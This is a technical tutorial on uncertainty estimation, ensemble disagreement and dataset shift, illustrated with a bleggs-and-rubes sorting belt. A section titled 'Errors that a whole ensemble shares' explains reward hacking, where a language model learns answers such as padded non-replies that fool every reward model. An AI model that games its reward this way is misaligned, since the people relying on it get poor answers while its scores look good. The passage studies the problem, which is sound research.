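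More of the same data could still help even if the result is flat, because the fall may be too slow to detect. If one object in a million is a red egg, going from 1,000 to 10,000 objects lowers the expected mutual information only from 0.692 to 0.686. The test would almost certainly miss this drop, although enough objects from the same belt would eventually resolve the ambiguity. More data could also help even if the result is a rise. When Young's two hypotheses differed in how quickly the curve varied, the epistemic term at a moderately distant point rose until there were about 12 measurements and then declined.

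The test also requires a list of hypotheses from which to simulate data and compute exact values. An engineer with only a trained network would have to use an ensemble's estimate instead, and the collapse experiment shows that this estimate can fall by a factor of more than 600 while the true value stays the same. Fellaji and colleagues found the opposite error in ensembles and similar methods, whose estimates usually fell as the training set grew but sometimes rose. They attribute the rises to poor approximations of the posterior. Young leaves open whether a black-box model can provide any evidence, even of a weaker kind, that more of the same data would be useless.

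## Recognising cases where only one score is high

An engineer who has a trained ensemble but no list of hypotheses must rely on the two scores, and often only one is high. The 20 cm red cube is novel, but the hypotheses agree about it. They disagree about the 10 cm red egg, although its size is ordinary. Both kinds of mismatch occur in real systems, where the low score is sometimes correct and sometimes misses a problem.

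### Agreement far from the data

The input (1, 1000) from van Amersfoort and colleagues is a simple case of novelty without disagreement. The label depends only on the sign of the first feature, so models that have learned to ignore the highly abnormal second feature will all predict the same label.

A trained model may not ignore a feature completely, though. Suppose each model is a linear rule, fitted by least squares to its own sample of 1,000 examples. Chance patterns in each sample give the second feature a small positive or negative weight, typically about 2% the size of the first feature's. If the second feature's value is 1,000 times the first's, it outweighs the first by roughly 20 to 1, and nearly half the models label the input negative. Decision trees that split only on the first feature would all label it positive. So the same input can cause severe disagreement or none, depending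 on the type of model, and the trees' agreement is not evidence that the second feature is harmless.

van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained an ensemble of neural networks on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes. It was certain everywhere else, including far from both crescents, which they attribute to a lack of diversity among the networks. Their own method scores an input by its distance from the nearest class centre in a network's features, and it was certain only near the data.

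### Exact inference has the same problem

D'Angelo and Henning's two-hypothesis thought experiment suggested that an exact Bayesian posterior might not do better than an ensemble, which only approximates it. They tested this on problems where they could compute the posterior exactly, using the fact that an infinitely wide neural network with random weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's design.

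One experiment used 20 training points from two round clusters, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and treated the labels as numbers to predict. It mapped the posterior's standard deviation across the plane. With an RBF kernel, the standard deviation was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, a very common design that sets negative signals to zero, it didn't match where the data lay, although the model still solved the task.

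D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons. Under the ReLU kernel, some inputs have more uncertainty than others before any data arrive, and the correlation between two inputs doesn't simply decrease with distance. We can check both at the origin, halfway between the clusters, where the density is about 1/1,500 of its value at a cluster centre. Their formula for one hidden layer gives a prior variance of 1.5 at the origin and 3.5 at a cluster centre, so the origin starts with less uncertainty. One noise-free observation at each cluster centre then removes 77% of the variance at the origin, compared with less than 0.1% under the RBF kernel.

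D'Angelo and Henning sampled the weights of small finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, and got maps similar to those for infinite networks. When they arranged the training points in two concentric rings, the RBF kernel and a network built to resemble it showed high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, but ReLU networks did not.

On images, the RBF kernel lost its advantage. D'Angelo and Henning trained on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, then used the posterior's standard deviation to detect either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing:

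| Kernel | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, length 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The RBF kernel compares images pixel by pixel, and some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some new examples of the right digits were. No length scale could fix that. The ReLU kernel scored well here, but the points where it was most certain barely looked like digits.

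Low uncertainty far from the data can also be correct. In another experiment, on data from a noisy sine wave, a kernel that assumed a repeating pattern gave low uncertainty well outside the training range. Its test error was about half that of the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its low uncertainty made it worse at detecting novel inputs. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict.

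### Is uncertainty the inverse of density?

Many researchers expect hypothesis disagreement to be high where input density is low. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* states as a general property that model uncertainty rises as the density of the training data falls. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) treats the distance to the nearest class mean and the variance across predictions as two estimates of the same epistemic uncertainty.

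The claim has a respectable derivation. In 1995, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, started from a model that makes a separate estimate for each bin of inputs. Suppose the sorter predicts an object's weight by averaging the training objects in the same 1 cm size bin. If individual weights vary around the bin's true average with variance $\sigma^2$, an average of $n$ objects has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A bin of width $V$ holds about $N\,p(x)\,V$ of the $N$ training objects, so

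$$\text{variance at } x\;\approx\;\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(x)\,V}.$$

The bin centred on 10 cm holds about 383 of the 1,000 objects and the bin centred on 12 cm holds about 61, so the variance of the estimate is about six times as high at 12 cm as at 10 cm.

Williams and colleagues extended this to models built from smooth, overlapping functions, provided that each prediction depends mainly on nearby training points. They tested three such models on 1,000 points drawn from two bell curves, and a small neural network on 200 points. In all four, the inverse of the variance closely tracked the density where data were plentiful.

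They also say that the relationship is limited "at best" to regions of high density, which makes it a poor basis for detecting novelty. The 20 cm bin is empty, so the formula gives an infinite variance. In practice, the prior determines the variance of an empty bin, and it may well give the same value at 15 cm and 20 cm. A single stray 20 cm object in the training set would cut the variance in its bin to $\sigma^2$ or less, although objects of that size would still be extremely rare. At 10 cm, where the relationship works, the uncertainty it describes is only 1/383 of the ordinary variation in weight.

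Results from these models may also not generalise because, with the noise level fixed, the models' uncertainty depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the labels. The same is true of D'Angelo and Henning's Gaussian processes. Disagreement in such a model is already a kind of novelty score, so finding that it follows density gives little evidence about classifiers whose disagreement depends on the labels.

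In Bayesian linear regression, the link between disagreement and input density depends heavily on the shape of the data. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) derives its uncertainty from a single bell curve, centred on zero and fitted to the training inputs. This works if the inputs form one cloud around zero. With D'Angelo and Henning's two clusters, the fitted curve peaks at the origin, where there are almost no data. Every linear model without a constant term predicts zero there, so the hypotheses can't disagree.

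In an experiment reported in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) found that a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty fell, on average, as input density rose. They generated four-pixel images so that they knew the exact density of each one. Each pixel's brightness came from a distribution that peaks at mid-grey and falls to zero at black and white. They trained the network on 5,000 images to predict a weighted sum of the pixels, then tested it on 3,000 points spread across the possible images.

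They call this approximate inverse proportionality, but the relationship is weaker than that. Density is zero for any image with a completely black or white pixel, so inverse proportionality would require infinite uncertainty there. The design also can't separate the effect of density from that of distance from the centre. The all-grey image has the highest density and is also the most central, so a model whose uncertainty only grew towards the edges would produce a similar trend. Two clusters with a gap between them would have been a better test.

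In a larger experiment, Ancell and colleagues trained networks to measure the brightness of a spot in a noisy image and set an alarm to trigger on 5% of familiar images. The alarm missed at least 30% of ordinary photographs. The exact figure is unclear because the paper first gives 60–70% as the share flagged, then as the share missed.

Epistemic uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs in Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), but whether it does so depends on the size of the network and the amount of training data. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) varied both, for ensembles of ten networks and for dropout, and measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. With handwritten digits as the familiar data, mutual information was higher on pictures of clothing in every setting. With CIFAR-10 photographs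 as the familiar data, it was lower on pictures of house numbers than on the photographs for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many. In those settings, it detected unfamiliar inputs less accurately than guessing would. It worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data.

Some disagreement scores follow input density because they measure how much the models' density estimates differ. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) compares the densities that several generative models assign to an input. If $w_m$ is model $m$'s share of the sum of these densities, the score is $1/\sum_m w_m^2$. The score equals the number of models when all the densities are the same and is close to 1 when one model supplies nearly all of the sum.

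An ensemble might consist of five bell curves for size, each with a mean of 10 cm, and with standard deviations evenly spaced from 0.97 to 1.03 cm. A 20 cm cube scores 1.6, low enough to be flagged as novel. Any 10 cm object scores 5.0, including the red egg, because the calculation uses only size, not colour or shape. "Ensemble disagreement" in a system's documentation can refer to models that predict labels or models that predict densities, so an engineer needs to know which kind the system uses. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that perfect density models would all agree that an unfamiliar input is unlikely, so the method also relies on the models being imperfect.

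### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs can have more serious consequences when training language models. Developers often train them with a *reward model*, which scores an answer by how much people would probably like it. As the language model learns to get higher scores, its answers drift from the ones people rated. It may then produce bad answers that score well, a problem called *reward hacking*.

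Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether an ensemble of reward models would catch these answers. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then used further seeds to turn each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they diverged on new answers. For two of the three tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Further training of the language model increased the disagreement.

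Using an ensemble reduced reward hacking, but the reward models still agreed on some bad answers. Summaries became too short when the language model trained for factual accuracy and too long when it trained for overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Such a reply is unlike the answers that people rated, but it probably resembles them in the features that the reward models had learned to value, such as length and a helpful tone.

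Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose a padded answer deserves a score of 0, but each of 25 reward models scores it 2 points too high, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation of the individual errors to about 0.1, but the average is still about 2 points too high. The spread between the models is 0.5, the same as it would be without the shared error. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for training. As the ensemble grows, the language model approaches the performance it would have had with the true reward if the errors average out to zero, but reward hacking persists if the reward models share errors.

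Where the models come from therefore matters more than how many there are. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from one pretraining run were too similar, and that ensembles built from separate runs generalised better. This is a reason to be wary of designs that use less compute, such as the one in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which puts ten scoring heads on one network. Models from separate runs can still learn the same things from the ratings. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that if every judge rewards the same spurious feature, the ensemble can be confident and wrong.

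Whole language models can also agree on wrong answers to ordinary questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The test covered legal knowledge rather than novelty, but shared errors keep a disagreement score low in both cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that when every model is wrong, comparing their answers reveals the failure only if the answers differ.

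The results for programming are more encouraging. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes one model that wrote three differently structured programs with exactly the same mistake. Different models often didn't share such mistakes, so comparing them recovered some of the missing disagreement. Adding a model with a different origin is worth trying, but the results on the legal questions show that it won't always help.

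### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates each level. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent gets a reward for reaching the coin. "Reach the coin" and "go right" explain the reward equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand end.

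Everything on the screen is familiar, including the coin. A novelty score based on small patches of the picture, or on how often each kind of object appears, would therefore be low. The level is novel only in a representation that includes the coin's position relative to the end of the level, which never varied in training. The red egg example is similar, with colour and shape in place of position and object.

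The disagreement is also easy to miss. If the coin is halfway along the level, both rules send the agent right until it reaches the coin, so comparing next moves would show no disagreement in the first half of the level. Comparing intended destinations would show it as soon as the coin came into view. The ensemble also needs at least one agent that follows each rule. If all the agents had learned to go right, they would all run past the coin and show no disagreement.

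The classifier that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs can go wrong on familiar inputs. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung, and that 80% of those patients, and nobody else, already have a drain. A drain detector is then wrong on only 2% of X-rays, and it disagrees with an accurate collapsed-lung detector on the same 2%. These X-rays are all of untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A training set of 10,000 X-rays would contain 200 of them, so a collapsed lung without a drain would be a familiar combination even in a representation that recorded both features.

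In this version, the labels favour the correct rule, so the ambiguity remains only for a learner that tolerates a 2% error rate or finds drains much easier to recognise than collapsed lungs. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, the labels would fit both rules equally well, and an untreated patient would be a new combination of familiar features.

A novelty score computed from the classifier's own features would miss the problem in either version. If those features record only the drain, an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung looks like an X-ray of a healthy lung, the most common kind in the training set. A general check that the image is a chest X-ray would also pass it.

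### Digits that nobody can read

A blurred digit, by contrast, can be hard to label because nobody can tell from the image which digit it is, as in van Amersfoort and colleagues' example of a 3 that resembles an 8. This uncertainty is aleatoric, as it is for the grey sphere, and models that all give the two digits equal probability don't disagree. D'Angelo and Henning measure disagreement instead of total entropy because total entropy could make an ambiguous digit look unfamiliar.

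Real scores don't always separate the cases this clearly. If the networks are overconfident, three may be sure that the digit is a 3 and two that it is an 8, which gives the same mutual information as the red egg. A distance score can also be high for an ambiguous input. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained their model on two overlapping classes, its distance score rose in the overlap, even though there were training examples there. They write that they have no formal way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart with their method.

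People's answers can help, but one answer each isn't enough. Two labellers who haven't been told the rule may disagree about a red egg, just as they may disagree about a blurred digit. But if each of them labels ten red eggs, one will probably say "rube" every time and the other "blegg" every time, because each is following a rule. The same person would probably give a mixture of answers for ten images halfway between 3 and 8.

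### What to check when only one score is high

If novelty is high and disagreement is low:

1. Find the feature that raised the novelty score and ask whether it could affect the label.
2. Vary that feature and see whether any model's prediction changes. If none does, the models may all be ignoring it, and their agreement is not evidence that it is irrelevant.
3. Look for a missing hypothesis by testing the ensemble on inputs that separate known rival rules, such as red eggs or padded replies. If the models still agree, a model with different pretraining and different labels may supply the missing rule.
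4. If the agreement comes from an assumption built into the models, such as a repeating pattern, find out whether anyone has evidence that it holds this far from the data.

If disagreement is high and novelty is low:

1. Look at the individual predictions. Five models at 50% point to a noisy label, while confident opposite answers suggest rival rules or overconfident models. Repeated labels from the same person can help to tell these apart.
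2. Make sure that the models are using the same scale. Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still give very different scores, so compare the gap between two answers to the same question.
3. Look for a blind representation. Work out which features the rival rules use, then rescore novelty with those features counted jointly, such as colour with shape or the coin's position with the end of the level.
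4. If the input is still familiar, check each rule's error rate on similar training examples. The rules may differ on a small group that the training set does contain, as with the untreated patients, or there may be too few examples to choose between them.

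## Deciding whether the inputs or the labelling rule have changed

On the original belt, red eggs are rare enough for an engineer to examine by hand. If a new supplier takes over and half of all eggs arrive red, unseen combinations of colour and shape become common, and so do objects on which the colour rule and the shape rule disagree. The engineer then has to decide whether only the objects have changed or whether the trainer now labels them by a different rule, because a new rule could make the old labels misleading.

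### Which factor changed

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ can be factored in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use *dataset shift* for any difference between the joint distributions in training and deployment. They then name the main kinds by the factor that changes:

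| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | On the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | Larger cubes and eggs arrive |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | The share of rubes rises from 50% to 80% |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | The trainer starts calling red cubes bleggs |

They use the term covariate shift only for problems where the features determine the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether a card payment is fraud. They use prior probability shift for problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. For this second kind of problem, they define concept shift as a change in $P(x\mid y)$ while $P(y)$ stays fixed. If both distributions change at once, they consider the problem currently impossible to solve.

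Researchers don't use the names in the table consistently. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced "covariate shift" in 2000, and his definition mentions only the change in inputs. Amos Storkey's 2009 chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* uses the term for data generated by $P(y\mid x)P(x)$ in which only $P(x)$ changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in $P(y\mid x)$, and others that used "concept drift" for dataset shift in general.

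Later definitions still differ. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit scoring, uses "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) requires both $P(y\mid x)$ and $P(x\mid y)$ to change. Suppose half of the rubes become egg-shaped, while rubes remain half of all objects and the trainer goes by colour throughout. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call this concept shift if the label causes the features, because $P(x\mid y)$ has changed and $P(y)$ has not, but covariate shift if the features determine the label. An engineer whose monitoring software reports "concept drift" should check which distribution the software compared.

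### A change in the world or a gap in the learner's knowledge

All these terms describe a difference between two distributions, whereas concept ambiguity describes what a learner knows. The sorter has an ambiguous concept on its first day, before anything has shifted. If the trainer then tells it to sort by colour, the ambiguity is gone and doesn't return, however many red eggs arrive.

Concept shift can also occur without ambiguity. Suppose the trainer decides that red cubes are bleggs from now on. The 10 cm red cube is still the most ordinary object on the belt, and every model in the ensemble still labels it a rube. Novelty and disagreement both stay low while the sorter mislabels every red cube. Neither score uses labels from deployment, so the trainer's decision doesn't affect either one. More generally, Ginsberg and colleagues state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone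 can identify without such labels.

### One supplier, three diagnoses

Return to the new supplier, and assume the trainer has always gone by colour. The belt used to carry 50% red cubes and 50% blue eggs. It now carries 50% red cubes, 25% blue eggs and 25% red eggs. The kind of shift depends on which features the sorter records:

| Features recorded | Change in the inputs | Change in the share of rubes, given the features | Diagnosis |
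|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Red eggs rise from 0 to 25% | None | Covariate shift |
| Shape only | None | Among eggs, from 0 to 0.5 | Concept shift |
| Colour only | Red objects rise from 50% to 75% | None | Covariate shift |

If shape is the only feature used, this is concept shift by the strictest definition. Cubes and eggs still arrive in equal numbers, but all eggs used to be bleggs and now half are rubes. The labelling rule seems to have changed only because colour was left out, just as leaving out a feature can make an unfamiliar object look familiar.

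If colour is the only input, the change could equally be diagnosed as prior probability shift. The share of rubes has risen from 50% to 75%, but $P(x\mid y)$ hasn't changed, because every rube is still red and every blegg is still blue.

Faulty measurement can produce the same records. If an ageing colour sensor reads half of the blue eggs as red, the log again shows 25% red eggs. But those eggs are still blue, and the trainer still calls them bleggs, so a colour sorter that made no mistakes with the new supplier is now wrong on a quarter of the belt. For this reason, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues separate changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They reproduce each change on a baseline with known labels, then estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. In experiments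 on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved both estimates.

### What labels can settle

"Covariate shift" is the right name for the colour-and-shape row only because we assumed the trainer had always gone by colour. We can't confirm this from the training distribution, which gives red eggs zero probability and so doesn't define the share of rubes among them. As *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) explains, $P(y\mid x)$ can take any value on a set of zero probability without affecting the distribution.

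Suppose instead that the trainer used to go by shape and switched to colour on the day the new supplier started. This is a concept shift, but the training data, the deployed objects and even the labels on those objects are the same as if the trainer had always meant colour. Existing theory often measures concept shift by how far the old and new labelling rules differ on average. For the same data, the average difference over the new belt is 0 if the trainer always meant colour and 25% if the trainer once meant shape. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats this as a flaw in the theory.

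Labels on today's red eggs show which rule applies now, which is usually what the sorter needs. To tell whether the rule has changed, the engineer also needs to know how the trainer would have labelled red eggs before the new supplier arrived. For objects like those in the training data, the old labels already show this. If the trainer now calls red cubes bleggs, for example, fresh labels on a few of them would reveal the change.

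Even inside the support, unlabelled data can fit two kinds of shift that have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose the sorter has only a colour sensor, which reads every blegg as blue but also misreads one rube in five as blue. With equal numbers of rubes and bleggs, 40% of readings are red, and a sorter that follows the readings is wrong on 10% of objects. At a new factory, 64% of readings are red:

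- Under covariate shift, a blue reading still has a one-in-six chance of being a rube, so the error rate falls to 6%.
- Under prior probability shift, the sensor still misreads one rube in five. Rubes must then make up 80% of objects, so the error rate rises to 16%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that any method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift must sometimes get it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Here, knowledge of how the sensor works favours the 16% figure, but the engineer has to get that knowledge from outside the data.

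### Where importance weighting fails

The standard remedy for covariate shift, *importance weighting*, also goes back to Shimodaira. Each training example gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the training density and $q$ the deployment density. If $P(y\mid x)$ is unchanged and the training distribution covers every deployed input, the weighted average loss on the training data estimates the loss in deployment. A learner can also minimise this weighted loss to fit the new inputs better. Shimodaira found that this helps mainly when the model is too simple to express the true rule, since a model that can express it will learn it from enough unweighted data anyway.

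If red eggs had made up 1% of the training set, each would get a weight of 25. The ten red eggs among the 1,000 objects would carry a quarter of the total weight. The error estimate would be usable but noisy, because a single mislabelled egg could move it by 2.5 percentage points.

Training contains no red eggs, so there are none to weight. Red cubes get a weight of 1 and blue eggs 0.5, and the shape rule has no errors on either, so its estimated error in deployment is zero, while its true error is 25%. The weights average 0.75 instead of 1, which is a warning sign, but people often rescale weights to average 1, and that removes it. Computing the weights from shape alone doesn't help either, because the inputs then appear unchanged, all the weights equal 1, and the estimate is still zero.

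*Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) notes that methods for covariate shift often require a bounded density ratio. The red eggs violate this condition as badly as possible.

### Bounds that combine input change with disagreement

A learning bound from Shai Ben-David and colleagues brings input change and disagreement together. It uses the discrepancy $d(P,Q)$ defined earlier, the largest change in the disagreement rate of any two rules. It also uses the *ideal joint hypothesis*, which Mishra and Liu define as the rule $h^*$ with the smallest total error across training and deployment. Writing $\lambda$ for that total, any rule $h$ satisfies

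$$\text{error}_Q(h)\;\le\;\text{error}_P(h)+d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The proof uses the disagreement bound. When $h$ is wrong on a deployed input, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most $d$, and their disagreement rate in training is at most the sum of their training errors.

For the shape rule on the new supplier's belt, both sides equal 25%, but which term accounts for the 25% depends on the features recorded. With colour and shape recorded, the colour rule is right everywhere, so $\lambda=0$ and $d=0.25$. With only shape recorded, the inputs look the same as before, so $d=0$, but no rule based on shape can achieve a total error below 25%, so $\lambda=0.25$. An engineer can compute $d$ without deployment labels, but not $\lambda$, and with only shape recorded, $d$ would not reveal the error.

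Instead of searching every pair of rules, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), fix the classifier $\hat h$ that is actually in use. They then train one rival, a *critic*, to agree with it on training inputs and disagree on deployed ones. The critic's disagreement rate in deployment minus its rate in training is its *disagreement discrepancy*, written $\Delta$. With $n_P$ training and $n_Q$ deployment inputs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in deployment is at most

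$$\text{error}_{\hat P}(\hat h)+\hat\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Pn_Q}},$$

where the hats mark estimates from the samples. This requires a single true rule for both places, and that rule must not have a larger discrepancy with $\hat h$ than the critic does.

For the shape sorter, the critic is the colour rule and $\hat\Delta$ is about 0.25. With 1,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the square root adds 0.107, so the bound is about 36%. A colour sorter gets the same bound, because its critic is the shape rule, although its true error is zero. If the critic can use only shape, $\hat\Delta$ is close to zero and the shape sorter's bound is about 11%, well below its true error of 25%. The assumption about the critic fails here because the true rule isn't among the candidates. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* adds that the bound depends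 on how well training finds the critic with the largest discrepancy, because in practice training maximises a substitute for the discrepancy.

Mishra and Liu noticed that ordinary red cubes occur in both the training and deployed data, so the critic is trained to agree and disagree with the classifier about the same objects. Their method, ODD, trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployed ones, and gives a deployed input less weight in the disagreement term when it looks like a training input. With the classifiers' output scores as features, ODD reduced the average gap between predicted and true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 percentage points, but the share of valid bounds, those that didn't overstate accuracy, fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. Averaging a model's confidence gave a smaller gap, 10.9 points, but overstated accuracy about 90% of the time. I would use the looser bound,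 without ODD, if an overestimate could hurt somebody.

### Tests for harmful shift

Some changes in the inputs do no damage. A colour sorter handles the new supplier's red eggs perfectly, and an alarm that sounds at every change soon gets ignored. Ginsberg and colleagues define *harmful covariate shift* as a change in the inputs that may weaken a model's ability to generalise. Their test, Detectron, works on a small batch of unlabelled inputs:

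1. Train a rival that matches the training labels but disagrees with the deployed classifier on as much of the batch as possible. Disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the rival disagreed and train another rival on the rest, up to five in all.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any rival disagreed.
4. Repeat this 100 times on batches of the same size from held-out training inputs. Raise the alarm if the deployed batch's share exceeds 95% of theirs.

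With ten tissue slides from a new hospital, Detectron flagged the change in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best competing method. With ten images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble CIFAR-10, the figures were 37% and 33%. Accuracy falls in all of these benchmarks, so they don't show how often Detectron would flag a harmless change.

The belt example suggests that it could do so often. Suppose a batch of 20 objects includes five red eggs, and a colour sorter and a shape sorter each have the other's rule as a rival. Both get a disagreement rate of 25%, although only the shape sorter is making mistakes. If the rivals may use size, a batch of 20 cm red cubes can also trigger the alarm, because the contrived 15 cm rule disagrees with the sorter about every cube. The more flexible the rivals, the closer a search for disagreement comes to an ordinary novelty test. Ginsberg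 and colleagues report that rivals trained for too long disagree on nearly all inputs, including familiar ones.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that samples rival hypotheses instead of searching for them. D3M gives the network's last layer a probability distribution over its outputs and draws many sets of labels for a batch. It measures the largest disagreement between any of these sets and the average prediction, then compares the result with the same measurement for familiar batches. It doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which matters when those data are medical records.

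A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups, its accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the change. D3M's detection rates on the standard benchmarks look close to Detectron's, but the comparison favours D3M because it was allowed a 10% false alarm rate, while the Detectron figures are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. The table also omits Detectron's stronger version, which scores batches by entropy.

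Sampling avoids most contrived rivals but can miss real ones. If the network's features preserve only colour, no choice of last layer will produce the shape rule. D3M also draws labels at random from the predicted probabilities, so a grey sphere with a 50% prediction produces disagreement half the time. A delivery full of grey spheres would therefore raise the alarm. The alarm would be correct, since accuracy would fall, but noisy labels would have caused it rather than an ambiguous concept.

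Other methods try to estimate the harm itself. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one, from Amoukou and colleagues, that trains a separate model to predict the classifier's errors. The shape sorter made no errors on the original belt, so such a model would have no examples to teach it that red eggs are a problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies large pretrained models for tabular data. It uses one signal to confirm that the inputs have shifted and another to estimate the loss of accuracy. The two signals had to be separate because shifts in income and hospital readmission data turned out to be harmless.

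*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the model's average risk since deployment and triggers an alarm when that average rises too far above its original level. A long period of good performance can delay the alarm. For example, after 900 deliveries without errors and 100 with a 25% error rate, the running average is only 2.5%.

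### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Once an engineer has some deployment labels, they can ask how much of a fall in accuracy each kind of change explains. The usual method changes the inputs first and then the labelling rule, and records the loss added at each step. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes this method and then extends it to subgroups. For the shape sorter, the input step requires knowing how the old rule labels red eggs. The whole 25-point fall comes from the inputs if the trainer always meant colour, and from the rule if the trainer used to mean shape.

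Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by comparing the rules only on inputs that are common in both places. They define a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is zero wherever either density is zero. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss at $x$ under the training and deployment labels. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

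$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed labels on shared inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

Cai and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployed ones, then using its probabilities to reweight both samples towards $S$.

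On the new supplier's belt, with colour and shape recorded, $S$ contains 60% red cubes and 40% blue eggs. The shape sorter labels both correctly under either set of labels, so all 25 points fall in the last term. If only shape is recorded, all three distributions are the same and all 25 points fall in the middle term. A change in the trainer's rule that affects only red eggs would also fall in the last term, so that term can't show that the rule stayed the same.

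Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting whether people had jobs. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis in advance:

| Training data | Main source of the fall | Remedy | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education levels; deployed in Maryland | Changed labels on shared inputs | Add education as a feature | 61% to 70% |
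| Only people aged 25 or under; deployed on all ages | Rare or unseen inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under; deployed on all ages | Change in the inputs, with more of it on hard familiar ones | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

The Maryland case is a real-data example of the shape-only sorter's problem, a missing feature. Education affects employment and is distributed differently in the two states, so leaving it out made the relation between the other features and employment appear to change. A method that looks only at recorded features could miss this cause. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, trace a loss of accuracy to a small set of features whose relation to the label has changed. Such a method could only identify shape as the source of the shape-only sorter's errors,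 when the problem is the missing colour.

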